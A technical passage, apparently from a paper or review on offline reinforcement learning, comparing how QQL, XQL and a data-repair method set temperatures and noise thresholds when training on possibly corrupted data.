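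QQL estimates its temperature, $\beta$, from the data. Under the Gumbel assumption, the 63rd and 83rd percentiles of the action values in a state lie $0.577\,\beta$ apart. QQL learns both percentiles and calculates $\beta$ from the gap, so a gap of 2 gives a temperature of about 3.5. Its other settings are the same for every dataset, whereas XQL performs worse on some datasets unless it is tuned separately for each. Using a single setting still lowers QQL's scores on some tasks. On SafetyHalfCheetah, a robot task with a safety constraint, QQL scores 60.3, while tuned XQL scores 66.2 and behaviour cloning 70.2. All these tests used uncorrupted data, and the temperature reflects how much action values vary, so it cannot simply replace the Huber threshold.

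Repairing the data before training needs a threshold too. Liu and colleagues use 0.20 for every dataset, which avoids separate tuning, but they found that this value worked best by comparing repaired states with the true ones. A lower threshold flags more clean states, and the repair then overwrites correct readings. The method rescales noise scores so that the highest in any dataset is 1, which means it would alter at least one state even in a clean log.

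Verifying a small sample of records would help with all of these choices. If 5 percent of the targets for some action are extreme, checking 20 of the extreme ones against video, a second sensor or a repeated trial could show whether most are errors or genuine. Statistics of the unverified targets cannot establish this, and the answer would settle whether a low threshold is safe for that action.
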